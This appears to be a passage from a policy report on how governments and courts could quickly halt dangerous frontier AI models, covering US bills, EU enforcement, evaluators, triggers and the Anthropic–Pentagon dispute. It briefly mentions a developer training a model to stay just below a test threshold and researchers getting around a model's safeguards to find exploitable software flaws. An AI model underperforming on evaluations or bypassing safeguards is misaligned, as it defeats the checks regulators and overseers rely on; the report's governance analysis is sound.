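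Several bills in Congress would give the US government power over models before release or in an emergency. LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* summarises Senator Josh Hawley's bill, and PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* summarises Senator Mark Warner's. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced a third in July, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). The last column of the table compares each penalty with Anthropic's third-quarter revenue of about $185 million a day.

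| Bill | What the government could do | Daily penalty | Share of Anthropic's daily revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawley | Test the most powerful models in a compulsory programme | At least $1 million | 0.5% |
| Warner | Obtain a model's weights at least 21 days before release | At least $100,000 | 0.05% |
| Lieu and Moran | Order a shutdown in an emergency | Up to $20 million | 11% |

The minimum penalty in Warner's bill would cost Anthropic less than a minute's revenue for each day of noncompliance. The bill also would not require approval before a model's release. The law firm King & Spalding notes in *From voluntary engagement to mandatory access* that the developer could release the model before the tests were finished, and that the bill has no process for settling disagreements about the results. A Senate draft from September would go further by imposing a duty of care on AI companies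 and letting the federal government block unsafe models, but it would override state AI laws, according to Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, accused Anthropic of "regulatory capture" in October 2025, over a year before Amodei published his November plan, meaning that a leading company was trying to shape the rules in its own favour. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that the plan has had a "chilly reception outside Anthropic". *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) had already asked of Amodei's September essay whether the industry should be allowed to police itself, and pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow.

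The charge is plausible because compliance costs weigh more on a small rival than on a company with billions in revenue. But under the framework for regulating advanced AI that Anthropic (2026) proposed in June, the rules would cover only developers that train models with more than 10^25 calculations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. Start-ups below those limits would be exempt, though large developers could still influence how officials apply the rules. Mowshowitz (2026) makes the opposite objection in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, calling even the standards Anthropic holds up as an example "woefully inadequate".

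### Orders and fines that bind during an appeal

Making a decision binding at once reduces the harm done while the case is in court and leaves a company less to gain by suing only to buy time. EU law already works this way, so the reform would matter more for Irish data protection fines and for American agencies that have to win in court first.

Making orders binding during appeal has had mixed results. Google changed its search results and its Android contracts while its appeals were pending, but Microsoft took 43 months to comply fully with an order that was binding throughout. The likely remedy for such delay is a daily penalty, which the AI Act doesn't clearly allow against model providers.

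This gap weakens the November open letter to EU leaders, whose signatories include the think tanks The Future Society and Pour Demain and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. As Uuk summarises it, the signatories want the Commission to follow its information requests with evaluations, then removal from the market and fines if necessary. The present Act allows all of this, but the Commission could not quickly punish a provider that ignored a request to withdraw a model.

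Faster enforcement is unfair to companies that obey a mistaken order and may be unable to undo the effects, as TikTok argued in Ireland. The case for immediate payment of fines is strong because a government can return the money with interest, but fines do the least to stop an urgent danger. The main protection against mistaken orders is a judge's power to grant a stay.

### Lighter review of temporary orders

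A regulator that expects judges to demand full proof of danger may never issue an emergency order, as happened for decades with American workplace safety. A lighter test, with judges asking only whether officials had serious evidence at the time, would address the regulator's fear of losing in court.

Anthropic's framework lists as one option letting an agency impose provisional remedies when a catastrophe is imminent, which would be reversed after a set period unless a court upheld them. Under EU law, by contrast, an order stands unless a judge suspends it. Anthropic's option would protect a company by requiring the regulator to justify the remedies in court. However, it would also reward the company for prolonging the case, because the remedies would end if the court didn't rule in time.

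Temporary orders can also become permanent through renewal. The GDPR's three-month limit on urgent orders guards against this, and a law could require stronger evidence for each extension.

### Deadlines for judges

Deadlines for regulators have worked in merger control and under the Digital Markets Act, but courts rarely have deadlines. Anthropic suggests fast-tracked lawsuits and expedited review. ByteDance's expedited challenge to its designation took 10 months, compared with 34 months for Apple's ordinary one.

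Courts ruled quickly on the American law on TikTok, but this did not lead to quick enforcement. In April 2024 Congress required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app by 19 January 2025 or face a ban, and sent any challenge straight to a federal appeals court. That court upheld the law in December. The Supreme Court did the same on 17 January, one week after hearing arguments and 268 days after President Biden signed the law. Three days later President Trump took office and postponed enforcement.

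Judges who hurry may make mistakes or defer too much to the government, and urgent cases push other people's cases back. Orders against frontier models will probably be rare enough to limit these delays. The risk of mistakes and excessive deference is a reason to set a short deadline only for deciding whether an order stays in force, and to leave the rest of the case on a slower track.

### Staff and evaluators in place before an emergency

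In the timeline for a dangerous model, the regulator spends 49 of the 76 days asking for information, waiting for it and testing the model. If independent evaluators already worked inside the company and could pass their findings to the regulator, an order could come after about 27 days. No other proposal here would save as much time before an order.

Amodei says Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators who have "employee-like access", and that a White House accord recommends similar steps across the industry. The open letter asks the EU to build its own capacity to verify providers' claims about computing power and test results. According to *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a commentary on OpenAI's June blueprint, the plan would make the Center for AI Standards and Innovation the US government's main evaluator of frontier models.

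A developer that chooses and pays its evaluator is likely to choose a lenient one. Anthropic calls this "evaluator shopping" and suggests that governments rate evaluators, assign them at random in high-stakes cases and support pooled funding. Its framework would also let evaluators publish their concerns, subject to rules on confidential information. These measures would still leave a shortage of qualified people, and the AI Office already competes with the companies to hire them.

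### Binding commitments and automatic triggers

Commitments avoid most litigation because the company has agreed to them. The simplest reform would be to make breaking a commitment an explicit ground for fining a model provider under the AI Act. Anthropic proposes something similar for the United States: developers would certify each year that they had followed their own safety frameworks and pay penalties for material misrepresentations. But OpenAI's dispute with the Midas Project centered on ambiguous wording in a framework OpenAI had written itself. A regulator would therefore have to approve the wording in advance, and could not negotiate it during an emergency.

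Triggers agreed in advance speed up action further, because nobody has to decide during a crisis whether the situation is serious enough. American reactor licences already use them. They set limits for safety equipment, and if a plant falls outside a limit and can't get back within it in the stated time, the operator must shut down or take another step the licence allows.

Anthropic's framework has a partial equivalent. It would let an agency seek a remedy only for listed violations: a missing report, an unqualified evaluator, too little time or access for the evaluation, or a finding by the developer or its evaluator of significant catastrophic risk. A court could settle the first three quickly even if experts still disagreed about the model, which would reduce delay caused by unclear law.

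Fixed triggers miss dangers that nobody has foreseen. The code of practice had no obvious category for OpenAI's incident on the German website, and a list of triggers could have the same gap. A trigger may also stop a harmless model because a document was late, and a developer can train its model to stay just below a test threshold. These problems matter less if the trigger imposes only a brief hold and the regulator keeps a general emergency power for cases the triggers don't cover.

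### Why strict review is worth having

Close review exposes regulators' mistakes. The European Commission's case against Qualcomm rested on faulty economic analysis, and within weeks of its order against IMS Health, a judge found the order legally doubtful. An emergency order is more likely to be wrong than an ordinary decision because officials have had less time to check the evidence.

A government could also use urgent powers to punish a company, and this risk grows if one department holds them all. Under Anthropic's proposed bill, the Commerce Department would in effect be the only agency able to stop a model, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill*.

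Small companies need courts at least as much as large ones, because they have fewer other ways to resist. A suspension that costs Google one quarter's growth could close a start-up. But only a rich company can afford a full rehearing with expert witnesses. A small company benefits more from a hearing within days at which the government has to produce its evidence.

### Anthropic against the Pentagon

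A dispute over military contracts tests these arguments, because the government acted against a frontier AI company within days. Anthropic did not allow the US military to use its model Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed that AI contracts permit "any lawful use". Most of the table's dates for the government's actions come from the appeals court's opinion, as reported in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

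| Date (2026) | Event | Days since the demand |
|---|---|---|
| 24 February | Hegseth demands that Anthropic accept the new terms within three days | 0 |
| 26 February | Anthropic refuses | 2 |
| 3 March | Hegseth formally determines that Claude is a supply-chain risk | 7 |
| 6 March | The Pentagon orders the removal of Anthropic's products within 180 days | 10 |
| 9 March | Anthropic sues in San Francisco and Washington | 13 |
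| 26 March | The San Francisco judge temporarily blocks the measures before her | 30 |
| 8 April | The Washington appeals court refuses to suspend the designation before it | 43 |
| Late August | The San Francisco judge rules for Anthropic | About 185 |
| 25 September | The Washington court rules for the Pentagon, 2–1 | 213 |

Two courts were involved because Hegseth had used two different laws. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin found the designation under one of them "illegal and baseless" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). She concluded that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views on AI safety. The majority in Washington rejected the claim of retaliation and accepted the Pentagon's fear that "overly constrained AI models" might shut down during military operations (Reuters, 2026, *US appeals court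 upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*).

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argues that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and that he skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress required, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) criticises the judges for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words pointed to different threats. The September ruling was still the latest on 20 November, when *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before* (Morse, 2026) predicted a rehearing and noted that the court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

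The prospect of a lawsuit from a rich company did not slow the Pentagon, which went from a demand to a formal determination in seven days. This suggests that political will matters more than the opponent's legal budget. A government department acting as a customer also has less to prove than a regulator alleging a breach.

The courts were also quick at first. Judge Lin ruled 17 days after Anthropic sued, and at that pace a court could review a 30-day safety order before it expired. Final judgment was much slower. The appeals court ruled 23 days after 2 September, the Pentagon's original deadline for removing Claude. Anthropic says the designation cost it billions of dollars in lost business. It could bear that and pay for two lawsuits at once, but few of the contractors subject to the same law could.

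The conflicting rulings suggest that judges should examine technical forecasts less closely than whether officials followed the procedure, had evidence and treated competitors alike. A court can't reliably test, in a few weeks, whether a model might fail in a military operation or help someone make a virus. The questions about officials are easier to check, and the answers would also show political abuse. Anthropic's own framework, published three months after the designation, would bar an agency from favouring or disadvantaging a developer for reasons unrelated to its models' risks.

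### Stopping a safe model or missing a dangerous one

A regulator can err by stopping a safe model, which deprives users of something useful and the developer of income, or by leaving a dangerous one available. Sacks worries more about stopping safe models. In September he told CBS News that fear of AI was "becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*). Requiring strict proof before an order makes regulators less likely to stop safe models but more likely to leave dangerous ones available.

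A made-up example shows how a short order changes the choice. Officials think there is a 20% chance that a model is dangerous. Each day a dangerous model is available does 2 units of harm, and each day a safe model is unavailable does 1 unit. An ordinary case takes two years (730 days). A 30-day order would keep the model off the market while evaluators tested it, and officials would use the result to decide whether it stayed off for the remaining 700 days. The tests wrongly find a safe model dangerous 10% of the time and a dangerous model safe 20% of the time.

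| Choice | Expected cost of stopping a safe model | Expected cost of leaving a dangerous one | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the model available until the case ends | 0 | 292 | 292 |
| Ban it until the case ends | 584 | 0 | 584 |
| Order a 30-day halt and test | 80 | 56 | 136 |
| Order a 30-day halt, with tests no better than a coin toss | 304 | 140 | 444 |

In this example, a two-year ban is better than waiting only if the chance of danger is above one third. The 30-day halt is better once the chance is above about 8%, so officials can reasonably order it on much weaker evidence. But if the tests are no more accurate than a coin toss, the halt's threshold rises back to one third. A short order therefore does little good unless evaluators are ready to run tests during it. If officials let the halt run to 120 days, the total cost rises from 136 to about 194, which is still lower than the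 cost of waiting.

In the example, harm accrues steadily, but some of the worst harms would not. If a model helped someone release a virus in the week after the model's launch, no later decision could reverse that. This favours acting early, because the developer of a safe model that was wrongly withdrawn could put it back on the market.

Even a reversible order can be expensive. If a fifth of Anthropic's revenue comes from the EU, as assumed earlier, a 30-day ban there would cost it about $1.1 billion in sales, and some customers would not return. The government could compensate companies for mistaken orders, as the Commission does when it pays interest on annulled fines. But officials who might have to explain a billion-dollar payment would have a new reason to hesitate before issuing an order.

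In June 2026 the US government imposed something close to a short, reversible order. Amazon researchers had found a way around the safeguards of Anthropic's Fable 5 model and used it to find security flaws in software and demonstrate how to exploit them. The Commerce Department then placed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Congress has exempted most export control decisions from the ordinary judicial review that other agencies face, so the department had little reason to prepare for a lawsuit. Roll Call reports that it lifted the controls later the same month. The controls restricted only foreign nationals, but Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone.
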